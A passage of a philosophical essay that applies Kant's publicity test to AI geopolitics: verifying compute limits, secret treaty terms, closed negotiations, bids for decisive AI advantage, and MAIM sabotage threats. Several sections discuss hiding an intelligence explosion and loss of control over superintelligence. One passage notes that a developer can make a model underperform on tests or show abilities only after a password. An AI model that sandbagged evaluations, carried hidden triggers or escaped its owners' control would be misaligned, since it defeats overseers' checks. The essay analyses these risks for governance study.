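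How easily a hidden reserve of computing capacity can be detected does not change the result of Kant's test. A reserve that nobody could ever find is as unjust as one that a satellite would spot in a week. But ease of detection does affect whether other states can sensibly sign the treaty.

### Inspection without giving everything away

Kant's test only requires a state to imagine announcing its maxim, but verification requires states to tell each other how many chips they have and what they do with them, and to check what they are told.

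A limit on computing capacity is unlikely to last unless states can check whether their rivals are complying, because a state that can't do so has little reason to comply itself. Kant's negative formula doesn't require such checks. His affirmative formula fits this situation better because it concerns maxims that need publicity to succeed. Kant explains that such maxims must respect the public's rights if they work by removing distrust. A good example is "We limit our capacity and let others check, so that they will limit theirs."

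Novak reports the philosopher García-Marzá's objection that the affirmative formula depends on real consequences and a real public's approval, so it is no longer a test of pure reason. Even if that is a flaw in Kant's system, a treaty between suspicious governments needs real disclosure. A bigger worry is that the formula seems too permissive. Two leading powers might need publicity to make a limit between them work, then use that limit to keep weaker states from catching up, even though those states could have defensible objections.

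Governments have respectable reasons to be wary of inspectors. A rival's inspector might copy model weights or learn what the army uses its AI for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, try to solve this by working out exactly what inspectors need to establish:

- The state has truthfully reported what it did with its declared chips.
- The reported work follows the rules.
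- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no large undeclared clusters.

Inspectors can check a state's declared chips and training without taking a copy of any model. Suppose a state declares a site with 50,000 chips and says it trained one permitted model there. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. The state then loads the model, its training data and its code into a sealed computer that both sides have examined. A program that both sides have approved repeats a random part of the training to see whether the results match, and tests the finished model against the treaty's rules. The computer reports only "pass" or "fail". Power meters at the site show roughly how much work the chips did. If the declared training accounts for only half of that work, the state has to explain the rest.

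The rival learns that the state kept its promise, but not how the model works. Some chips already have security features meant to allow such confidential tests, and Baker and colleagues mention a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But they expect that capable attackers could break the current security features, and many of the other tools don't exist yet.

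Scher and Thiergart say physical access can often make up for missing technology. Relying on access helps a treaty start sooner, but inspectors see more while the tools are immature. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities, where inspection would be hardest to arrange. Still, rivals have accepted a good deal of exposure before. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

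An inspection system is only about as good as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the method least likely to be noticed. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of detecting a violation of each of the four claims, then roughly:

P(caught) = the smallest of *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄

Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors would catch a false report 95% of the time, a forbidden use 90%, extra work on declared chips 80%, and an undeclared cluster 40%. A cheater would build an undeclared cluster, so better checks on declared chips would make no difference. But if three independent methods, such as satellites, chip records and whistleblowers, each had a 40% chance of exposing the cluster, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Baker and colleagues recommend overlapping methods for this reason, including rewards and protection for employees who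 report violations.

Better inspection tools would also leave governments with fewer excuses to refuse inspection. A state can publicly state the maxim "we refuse inspection in order to protect our trade secrets" when inspection means letting a rival's engineers read a company's code. That reason is much less convincing when a sealed computer reports only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a presumed violation. That presumption is fair only if the inspection protects what the state is entitled to keep secret.

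### Secret terms in published treaties

Kant called a secret article in public law a contradiction, and after the First World War governments wrote a similar principle into international law. Article 18 of the Treaty of Versailles, part of the Covenant of the League of Nations, required League members to register every new treaty for publication, and no treaty was binding until it was registered. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter also requires registration, but with a weaker penalty: a state can't rely on an unregistered agreement before any UN organ, though the agreement may still be binding.

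Novak sees *Perpetual Peace* as a forerunner of this norm and reads Kant as rejecting all secret treaties. The first preliminary article is narrower, covering only reservations for a future war. Kant's remark about secret articles supports her reading better.

The penalty in Article 102 hardly matters to states that want secrecy. If two allies secretly exempt a military AI system from a limit they have published, neither plans to take the other to the International Court of Justice over it. The exemption is unjust because other states may cut back their own programs in the belief that the published limit holds, and they would have every reason to object if they knew about the exemption.

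The worst historical example is probably the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union in August 1939. They published a promise not to attack each other and secretly agreed to divide Poland and other countries between them.

An AI treaty can harmlessly keep some details in an unpublished annex, such as the addresses of chip warehouses or the dates of surprise inspections. Publishing these details would help thieves and cheaters, and withholding them doesn't change what any state has promised. A fairly good check is to ask whether someone who had read only the published text would be wrong about what the parties are allowed to do. Omitting the inspection dates wouldn't mislead that reader, but omitting the exempted system would. The treaty should still disclose that the annex exists and what kind of information it contains.

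A secret promise to share model weights with an ally is less clear-cut. If no published agreement forbids the sharing, other states haven't been misled about a treaty. But citizens might reasonably object to their government giving away a powerful system, and the ally's neighbors might object even more. The government could announce which allies it would share weights with and for what purposes, while keeping the delivery arrangements secret. If it can't announce even that much, it is probably hiding the policy itself.

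The Cuban Missile Crisis is the hardest case for anyone who wants to rule out secret terms, because a secret promise probably helped to prevent a nuclear war. In October 1962, President Kennedy publicly offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from the island. Privately, his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would also leave Turkey, as long as the Soviets didn't reveal the promise. Turkey could have objected that the United States was bargaining with Turkish defenses without its knowledge. That objection is defensible, so the maxim fails the test even in Luban's version.

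A Kantian can answer that people may be glad of an action that was still wrong, but many will find this unconvincing. Even so, the Cuban missile crisis excuses at most a secret term in an emergency that left no time for anything better. The United States removed its missiles from Turkey within about six months, whereas a secret exemption from an AI limit would mislead other states for as long as the limit lasted.

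### Closed talks with a published result

Diplomats usually negotiate in private even when they intend to publish the result. Novak argues that negotiation is inherently ill-suited to publicity. Negotiators who make concessions in public risk looking like traitors to their own side. Public sessions also encourage speeches aimed at voters and give interest groups a chance to block one half of a trade before negotiators have agreed to the other. James Madison thought the convention that wrote the American constitution would probably have failed if it had met in public, because members would have been reluctant to back down. Woodrow Wilson campaigned for open diplomacy but insisted on keeping the 1919 peace negotiations secret.

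Novak argues that private talks about concessions can pass Kant's test, although they seem to fail it. A negotiator hides a concession because disclosure would stir up opposition and make the concession impossible, and Kant treats both effects as signs of injustice. But Novak says that nobody makes a concession for its own sake. She thinks the maxim is closer to "we discuss concessions in private so that we can reach an agreement both sides accept", which negotiators can publish without harm. She adds that Kant never required open meetings.

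Novak's argument is convincing as a defense of closed talks in general, but her wider maxim would also cover a negotiator who gives up safety inspections to win a contract for his friend's company. She accepts that secrecy can hide illegitimate concessions. The friend's contract gives citizens a new and defensible reason to object, so an honest statement of the maxim would have to include it. In practice, citizens will hear about the contract only if someone makes the negotiators explain the agreement afterwards.

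Governments also weaken their case for closed talks if they brief AI companies during the talks. They can hardly claim that secrecy keeps lobbyists from blocking a compromise when the lobbyists are the only outsiders who know its terms.

Novak discusses a proposal by the political theorists Mark Warren and Jane Mansbridge, who would let negotiators work in private if they publicly justify the result. The justification should give the best reasons for and against the agreement. These needn't be the reasons that moved the negotiators. This requirement is too lenient for Kant's test. Suppose negotiators leave small military models out of an AI limit because an arms manufacturer asked them to, and then tell the public that small models are harmless. Citizens can debate that claim, and it may even be true, but they haven't heard the negotiators' maxim. They are in much the same position as people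 who go before Luban's courts without knowing the judges' real aims.

The timing of publication also matters. Novak notes that closed trade talks have provoked mass protests, partly because citizens saw the terms only after they were settled. In Kant's test, we imagine announcing an action before taking it, and in most countries the decisive action is ratification. Closed AI talks can therefore pass if governments disclose that they are negotiating and on what subject, publish every term that affects what the parties may do, and give legislatures enough time to reject the result. States outside the talks should also see the text before it takes effect, since some of them may host the data centers or buy the chips that it restricts.

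Negotiators hide the least they would accept, and they often demand more than they want so that they have something to give up later. A government can admit to bargaining this way, because everyone expects it and the other side is free to refuse. It can't admit to giving a false count of its chips, because the other side will use that count to decide how low a limit it can safely accept. By the time the treaty takes effect, the chips it left out will be a hidden reserve.

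## Secret and declared bids for decisive advantage

A government might hide AI chips only as insurance, but one that bids for decisive advantage is trying to win. If it bids in secret, its maxim is roughly "we build our lead out of other states' sight, so that they find out too late to reverse it".

The police need secrecy for a raid only because the mafia would otherwise leave town, whereas in a secret bid for decisive advantage, other people's ignorance is part of the plan from the start. A government that announced the maxim of such a bid early would give its rivals time to respond, which it had meant to prevent.

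Experts disagree about whether anyone could gain such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some think it is possible. In this scenario, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and progress speeds up until even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons, such as missile defenses and cyberattacks that could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programs by force.

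*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists several ways an American bid for decisive advantage could fail. For example, automated research might not speed up progress enough, or superintelligence might not be able to stop a nuclear counterattack. A bid that would have failed can still be unjust, because Kant judges the maxim behind it rather than its outcome.

### What publication would set off

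If a government published this maxim while still two years from its goal, its rivals could respond in at least four ways. They could race, putting more money and chips into their own programs and skipping safety work to save time. They could form an alliance against that government, pooling their researchers and refusing to sell it minerals or chipmaking equipment. They could also steal its model weights or attack its data centers.

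In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the possibility of attack seriously. Nuclear powers leave one another alone largely because each could retaliate after a first strike. A state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might choose a limited war now, fought with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, over being helpless later. They cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence, because players suffer no real harm when they lose a game, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

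Opposition to a bid for decisive advantage is closer to universal than opposition in Kant's annexation example, because even the strongest power on a continent has much to fear from a rival's bid. Small countries without AI programs would also lose something, because they could no longer play great powers off against each other. Allies might prefer a friend's dominance to an enemy's, but they would then depend on that friend's continued goodwill.

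The bidder's own citizens also have grounds to object. Katzke and Futerman share Kokotajlo's worry that the few people who control such a system could use it to seize power at home. Some citizens and allies would still support the bid, so the opposition is nearly universal only in the sense that nearly everyone would have good reason to object.

### Why the race may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap: Why a Race to Artificial Superintelligence is Self-Defeating* argues that the race would endanger the state that runs it, whether or not anyone announces it. Kant's test instead concerns plans that would fail if they were announced.

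Their argument has two premises, which they take from people who favor racing and do not themselves defend. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require its military power to grow very suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.

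If both premises are true, a bidder's rivals will see its project as a threat to their existence. If they can steal its work, they will keep up with it. If its security prevents theft, they have a reason to attack. Better security could also make an attack easier, because it tends to concentrate the project in a few places.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a bidder might escape this dilemma. Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the bidder has no reason to race them. The bidder might deceive its rivals about its progress, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work. Or its rivals might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to be careful.

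A bidder that rivals fail to stop still has to control the system it builds. If that system can defeat every army in the world, it can defeat its owner's too, and sudden progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even so, a frightened government could rationally build superintelligence. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It counts a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, so building looks safer. But if China could show that it wasn't building one, and America's estimate of that risk fell from 20% to below 10%, holding back would look safer.

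They therefore model the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their argument requires that it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, has these two the wrong way round.) Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when:

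10*q* > 2*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)

This is true whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a modest amount of trust is enough.

The result depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. If a government thought winning alone was worth 12 points, it would race whatever the other state did. A secret bidder may well think this, since it expects to control its AI and to be safer with the lead than without it. *The Manhattan Trap* gives such a government reasons to think it has miscalculated, but Kant's objection would apply even if its calculations were correct.

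### Could anyone keep the advance secret?

Katzke and Futerman think China would notice an American project from its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Their argument is persuasive for a new data center, but the important advance might take place in data centers China already knows about.

An "intelligence explosion" is a very rapid advance in which AI systems do the research. Some researchers think a company could hide one, because a data center where AI systems do research looks much like one that serves customers. Most of the construction would be finished beforehand, and the explosion might last only a few months.

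On this view, AI workers would also keep secrets better than human ones. They can't go home and talk, and their employer can record everything they do and erase their memories. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of them while the rest of the staff worked on something else. If an employee did warn the public, people might dismiss the warning as more AI hype unless it came with internal documents or records of what the system had done.

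Skeptics reply that a company may need customers to improve its models, and that investors want to see growth before putting in tens of billions of dollars. A company could perhaps satisfy both by continuing to sell weaker models. Skeptics also say that foreign spies would find out anyway, and doubt there would be a sudden advance to hide. AI companies compete closely, and cheaper models tend to follow the best ones fairly quickly.

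Progress that is smooth inside a company can still look sudden from outside. Suppose a company's models improve by one step a month and it releases each model six months after developing it. The public is then six steps behind. If automated research raises the pace to four steps a month, the same delay leaves the public 24 steps behind.

Barnett and Scher suggest several ways for governments to detect secret projects, such as noticing when AI experts stop publishing or disappear from public life. Testing a rival's models would be of limited use, because a developer can make a model do badly on tests or show certain abilities only after someone enters a password.

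A large program would be very hard to hide, but its owner could plausibly conceal its progress for some months. That might be long enough for a bid to succeed, since a rival who knew the location of every data center could still respond too late. Partial secrecy also endangers the bidder, because rivals who know that a project exists but can't tell how close it is to success may assume the worst and attack it when it is still years from finishing.

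### The well-meaning bidder

Some people who favor a bid think the winner would use its power well. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who proposed in 2024 that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the technology. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped in 2024 that democracies could turn their lead into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of their position when the Soviet Union collapsed.

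A government with such plans might say that it hides them only because its rivals would wrongly assume that it meant to conquer them and would attack out of fear. Their attack, it could argue, would not show that the plan was unjust. The democratic state surrounded by monarchies could say something similar. Kant gives this defense some support, since he condemns statesmen who attribute hostile intentions to others and treat a neighbor's possible superiority as legal grounds for destroying it.

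The defense works only if the opposition would disappear once everyone understood the bidder's intentions. Suppose a country gains the power to switch off every other country's electricity, and everyone knows that its leaders don't want to use it. Hospitals elsewhere would still depend on those leaders' permission to stay open. Their successors might decide to use the power, and no court or alliance could stop them.

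In *The Science of Right*, Kant says that people have one right by birth, freedom, which he defines as independence from another's power to compel them. A decisive advantage takes this independence away from every other state, even if the holder never uses the advantage. The other states' objection would therefore be defensible in Luban's sense, and the holder couldn't answer it by explaining its intentions better.

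A bid for decisive advantage differs from the inequality that already exists between large and small countries. Luxembourg couldn't stop a French invasion, and nobody thinks France wrongs Luxembourg by having a larger army. But Luxembourg has allies, France has to worry about how other powers would react, and the balance of power can change over time. The bidder aims to remove all of these protections at once and keep them from returning.

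Aschenbrenner's deal has the same weakness. He expects rivals to accept it because they will have no other option, but for that reason they also couldn't make the winner keep its promise not to interfere.

A well-meaning government could avoid the objection by giving up its decisive advantage and placing its most powerful systems under an authority that it shares with other states and can't overrule. If it refuses because it trusts its own judgment more, it is asking other states to accept its discretion in place of their rights. Kant treats benevolence as a conditional duty and respect for rights as an absolute one, so sharing new medicines with other states can't make up for taking away their independence.

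This shows that a government couldn't attribute everyone's opposition to misunderstanding, though it doesn't settle what the government may do if it believes that a cruel rival is making the same bid.

### When the bidder no longer needs to hide

Kant concedes that "no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans." This qualification is minor in most of his examples, but it matters much more for a bid for decisive advantage, because the bidder is trying to gain such power.

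The result depends on when the bidder announces its plan. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals would need 18 months to build a comparable AI program, six months to form an alliance that could cut off the bidder's supplies, and one month to prepare an attack on its data centers. If the bidder announces the plan 24 months before reaching decisive advantage, all three responses could work. If it waits until three months before, only an attack would be quick enough. If it waits until two weeks before, none of the three would be quick enough.

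The maxim therefore fails the test at 24 months and passes at two weeks, although its goal is the same and the other states are by then in a much worse position. Waiting also removes those states' peaceful responses before their violent one. Aschenbrenner would likewise offer his deal only when victory was clear, partly to avoid last-ditch attacks.

A Kantian has a good argument that a government still fails the publicity test if it starts its bid in secret and announces it once it is strong. The imagined announcement has to come before the action, and the action began when the government adopted the plan. Its full maxim was "we hide our bid until we are strong enough to admit it", and rivals who had heard that at the start would have acted against it while they still could.

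This answer doesn't cover a state that was already far ahead before it decided to dominate anyone. Its companies might have gained the lead by selling ordinary products, or its rivals might have wasted a decade. If the state then declares that it will make its lead permanent, nobody can stop it. Publicity therefore doesn't defeat its maxim, and Kant's negative formula doesn't rule the maxim out. The affirmative formula doesn't justify the maxim either, because the state doesn't need publicity to succeed.

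### Dominance as declared policy

The US government openly seeks to lead the world in AI. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sent its senior leaders an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which accompanied a June directive on AI in national security, promises "technological overmatch against every adversary".

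A newer government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, declares that America is in "a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. On September 29, the president made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in general, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The website applies the term to school programs and to permits for data centers. The declaration may therefore not announce a bid to build AI far beyond human ability, although it sounds like one.

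In these statements, the government openly says it wants to be first. Its main reason is that whoever has the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. It doesn't say in them that it plans to disable other countries' nuclear forces, shut down their AI programs or keep them from ever catching up. "Unchallenged" could mean that no rival comes close or that no rival will be allowed to, and the government hasn't specified which.

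The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) is the most detailed of the military plans and the most modest about AI. It calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only for "competitive advantage" in military AI. It also aims to keep America's nuclear deterrent able to survive an attack. A decisive advantage would take that protection away from every other state, so a government that sought one would deny them something it insists on for itself.

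Other countries' reactions to these declarations are hard to interpret. China hasn't broken off relations. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), the two governments agreed in September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents. China may take "dominance" to mean selling more chips and software, which it can tolerate, or it may fear something worse and see no good way to prevent it. Either would explain why publicity hasn't defeated the policy, but only the first would be reassuring.

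A declared aim can also hide an undeclared one. Barnett and Scher describe how a national project might begin by trying to keep America ahead and turn into a bid for decisive advantage if the government later decided it wanted one. Officials could keep using the word "dominance", which is vague enough to cover both. To test the policy, we would have to ask them what the lead is for, what they would do to keep it, and what rivals could still do once America had won. If they could answer only the first question in public, we would learn little about their maxim from the published aim.

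### Would an ideal public close the gap?

An ideal public seems to solve the problem of superior power. Its impartial judges could reject a declared bid for permanent dominance even if nobody could resist it, and they would give the same verdict whether they judged it 24 months or two weeks before it succeeded.

But someone has to work out what impartial people would think, and they might disagree. Some might reject any arrangement that leaves every state at the mercy of another, while others might accept a single dominant power as the only way to stop governments from racing to build machines that none of them can control.

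Kant probably would have sided with the first judge. In the first supplement to *Perpetual Peace*, he prefers separate states, even with the risk of war between them, to a single power that has absorbed the others. He thinks laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. This is partly a prediction about how well large governments work, and AI might make it wrong by giving a ruler millions of tireless officials. A despotism that never collapsed would be no better, but the argument now depends partly on facts about government, which takes it far from "an experiment of pure reason".

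We could keep more of Kant's original test by imagining that everyone affected could block the plan, and then asking whether announcing it would lead them to do so. This removes the advantage of the strong, since a state that is far ahead would have to imagine rivals who could stop it. It also keeps Kant's idea that publicity defeats unjust plans through other people's actions. But it would let the mafia veto the police raid, so we would again need Luban's rule that only defensible objections count. We would then have to answer three questions instead of Kant's one: what people would do if they knew, what they would do if they also had the power to block the plan, and whether their reasons were good.

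Kant's text also supports a more direct objection to a declared bid. Right after his remark about superior power, he says that politics can agree with morality only within a federation of free states, and that all politics must aim to establish this agreement as far as possible. A state that can overpower all the others together can ignore such a federation whenever it likes, so the others would be members only on its terms. On this argument, a bid for permanent dominance is unjust whether or not the bidder hides it. The objection is fairly strong, but it depends on Kant's whole theory of law between states. Someone who rejects that theory can't reach the same conclusion from the publicity test alone.

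## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that suspects a rival of seeking a decisive advantage may want to sabotage the rival's AI project before it succeeds. Kant considers a similar plan in *Perpetual Peace*. He imagines a neighboring power that has grown formidable through its acquisitions and worries the weaker states around it. He asks whether those states may assume that it will oppress them because it can, and whether they may unite to attack it before it has injured them.

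### Kant's formidable neighbor

Kant denies that weaker states may attack a neighbor merely because it has grown strong enough to oppress them. If they announced a maxim of attacking such neighbors, he says, they would bring about the evil they fear sooner and more surely, because the stronger power would strike first. Their alliance would be "a feeble reed" against a ruler who knew how to divide his enemies, for instance by offering one of them a separate peace.

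As in the annexation case, this argument depends on who is stronger, because an alliance with the bigger army could announce its maxim and attack anyway. The fourth step of the test gives a better reason to reject the attack. The neighbor hasn't injured anyone, so it can defensibly object, and so can any other state that might someday grow strong enough to frighten others.

Later in the appendix, Kant compares politicians' excuses to the tricks of Jesuit casuistry. One is probabilism, the doctrine that a person may act on an opinion that is merely probable. Politicians practice it when they guess that another state has hostile intentions, or when they treat the probability that a peaceful state will become more powerful than their own as a legal ground for destroying it.

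Kant wasn't entirely consistent about this. Two years later, in *The Science of Right*, he wrote that in a state of nature a neighbor's alarming growth already wrongs a weaker state, which may then attack. The two passages are compatible if the stricter one covers only states that have joined a compact to keep the peace, which is how Kant describes his international cases. The United Nations Charter is at least a partial compact of this kind. Its members promise not to threaten or use force against one another, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval.

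### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for sabotaging AI projects, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

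Rivals fear that a state that builds superintelligence could overpower everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger even its allies. They therefore have reason to stop the project whatever the state intends. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals are also able to stop it, because the data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A government that expects sabotage should then see little point in trying to build superintelligence.

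Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses to a rival's AI project. States begin by spying on the project, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, if those fail, physical attacks on data centers. The top rung is a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are urging anyone to attack. If both sides understand the ladder, neither should mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

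The threat works only if each state's readiness to carry it out is "common knowledge". Kant's small states need the same strong kind of publicity before they can unite against a large neighbor.

States must also be able to see much of one another's work. Barnett and Scher say that red lines, the activities that would provoke sabotage, must be clear, announced and possible to monitor. A project's security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the model, but weak enough for rival governments to follow its progress and sabotage it. Hiding a data center's defenses normally wrongs no one, but under MAIM a rival may interpret unusually strong defenses as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects against sabotage in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

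Despite its name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM is preemptive and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. It resembles Kant's case because the saboteur acts before its rival has attacked anyone.

### Is it self-defense?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits a bid for total dominance. They think such a bid can count as an act of war, and that threatening to stop it is self-defense.

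The reply is strong if the state really is seeking decisive advantage. The neighbor in Kant's example has only grown more powerful, whereas such a state is already trying to take away everyone else's independence. The danger of losing control of the AI strengthens the reply further, because it threatens other states whatever the builder intends, just as explosives stored against a neighbor's wall endanger him even if the two are friends.

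But rivals mostly see chips, buildings and hiring, and have to infer the aim. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the plan's authors admit. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose one large AI project in ten is a bid for dominance, and foreign intelligence agencies raise the alarm about 80% of the real bids and 20% of the others. The chance that a project is a bid, given an alarm, is then:

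0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%

More than two thirds of the alarms would concern projects that weren't bids. A state that acted on every alarm would be doing roughly what Kant ridicules. If inspection cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2%, about 82% of alarms would concern real bids.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect frightened states to attack anyway, and think that agreed steps and inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely. This is a fair answer to someone who assumes that states would otherwise leave one another alone, but it doesn't show that any particular attack is justified.

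### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that MAIM would stop a determined state. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or its rivals wreck it, so it might as well try.

A small formula, which is a reconstruction, makes the objection precise. Let *m* be the chance that rivals stop the project, *G* the gain if it succeeds, and *c* any extra loss the government suffers if they stop it. Compared with giving up, trying pays when:

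(1 − *m*) × *G* > *m* × *c*

If the extra loss *c* is zero, trying is worthwhile whenever the project has any chance of success. But if the gain *G* is 10 points and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project, a *c* of just over 1.1 points is enough to deter the government. The objection therefore depends on the government losing nothing from sabotage beyond the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would lose more, because it would have to spend heavily on protection and face increasingly severe responses. They add that a government that pressed on would have revealed its intentions. However, a government that badly wants to win may put *G* far above 10, or think that losing the race would be worse than any penalty.

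David Abecassis raised the same doubt about costs in *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He also worried about the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues favor, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. If this led to superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would not have time to respond after seeing a state cross the line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be shorter.

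In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Nobody knows who is right, but if Wildeford and Delaney are, a state that sabotages its rival is destroying an AI project that never threatened its own survival.

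Critics have also complained that the red lines are vague. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be useless as a threshold but defend some ambiguity. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable". The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because a court decides what was reasonable and the accused can contest the charge, whereas under MAIM the state that feels threatened decides whether its rival has crossed the line. A laboratory that can't tell which research will provoke an attack is in much the same position as a citizen under secret law.

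Even sympathetic writers think the arrangement could become dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over a race because threats of sabotage would slow both sides down. But if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. They would then have to choose between risking war and letting a rival's project continue. Kant was pessimistic about such arrangements. In a 1793 essay, he compared peace through a balance of power to a house in Swift that was so perfectly balanced that it collapsed when a sparrow landed on it.

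### What happened when someone raised the subject

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. He urged the government to rehearse when and how it would intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event in early September, he discussed options ranging from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese data centers, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

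The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), describes the response. Hu Xijin, the former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat a strike on its AI data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases, data centers and targets in the United States. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called it reckless to attack a data center because of what it might be used for. Stokes conceded that strikes could draw the two countries into full-scale war.

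Hu's answer is fairly close to Kant's prediction that, in his case, the other side will arm when the weaker party talks openly about attacking first. But neither Stokes nor Hu was speaking for a government, and Hu said he wanted to prevent a war by deterring an attack. 蕃新聞 also reports that the two governments had agreed in May to set up a channel for further talks on AI safety and were preparing a first formal dialogue for mid-September. The episode is only weak evidence for Kant's forecast, because a published think tank report is very different from a published policy.

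Stokes's report is better evidence about probabilism. According to 蕃新聞, the report acknowledges that the first country to build AGI wouldn't automatically dominate the world, and that people might not clearly recognize AGI when it arrived. A state that bombed a data center on those assumptions would be acting on the probability that its rival was about to build AGI and the further probability that the rival could use it to gain superior power.

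### Does needing publicity make a threat just?

Secrecy helps a saboteur, but a government that privately resolved to disable any dangerous AI project would deter nobody until it acted. So a plan that fails Kant's test when officials keep it secret seems to depend on publicity once they use it as a deterrent.

Kant's affirmative formula covers maxims of this kind. It holds that a maxim that needs publicity to achieve its end agrees with both right and politics. He argues that a maxim that can succeed only through publicity must accord with the public's universal end, happiness. If it succeeds by removing distrust of politics, it must also respect the public's rights, because only then can everyone's ends be united. Kant postponed further explanation but never provided it.

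Taken literally, the affirmative formula approves some terrible things. A kidnapper has to tell the family what he wants, although he would rather the police didn't hear. Terror often works only if everyone hears the threat. In October 1941, after the French resistance killed the German commander in Nantes, the occupation authorities put up posters announcing that they would shoot fifty hostages, and fifty more unless someone helped them catch the killers. If they had shot the hostages secretly, the policy would have failed, since its purpose was to frighten the population into obedience. The negative formula doesn't condemn the policy either, because the Germans had enough power to announce their maxim safely.

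A defender of Kant can point to his second reason. The posters worked by spreading fear, whereas Kant is thinking of maxims that succeed because they remove distrust, as when a government publishes its accounts so that people will lend it money. This defense convincingly explains what Kant intended, but it changes his formula. Needing publicity is no longer enough, and we also have to ask how publicity helps the plan succeed.

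Scholars disagree over how much the formula can do:

- Domingo García-Marzá thinks that, because it depends on a real public's approval, it may even seem inconsistent with the negative formula, as Novak reports.
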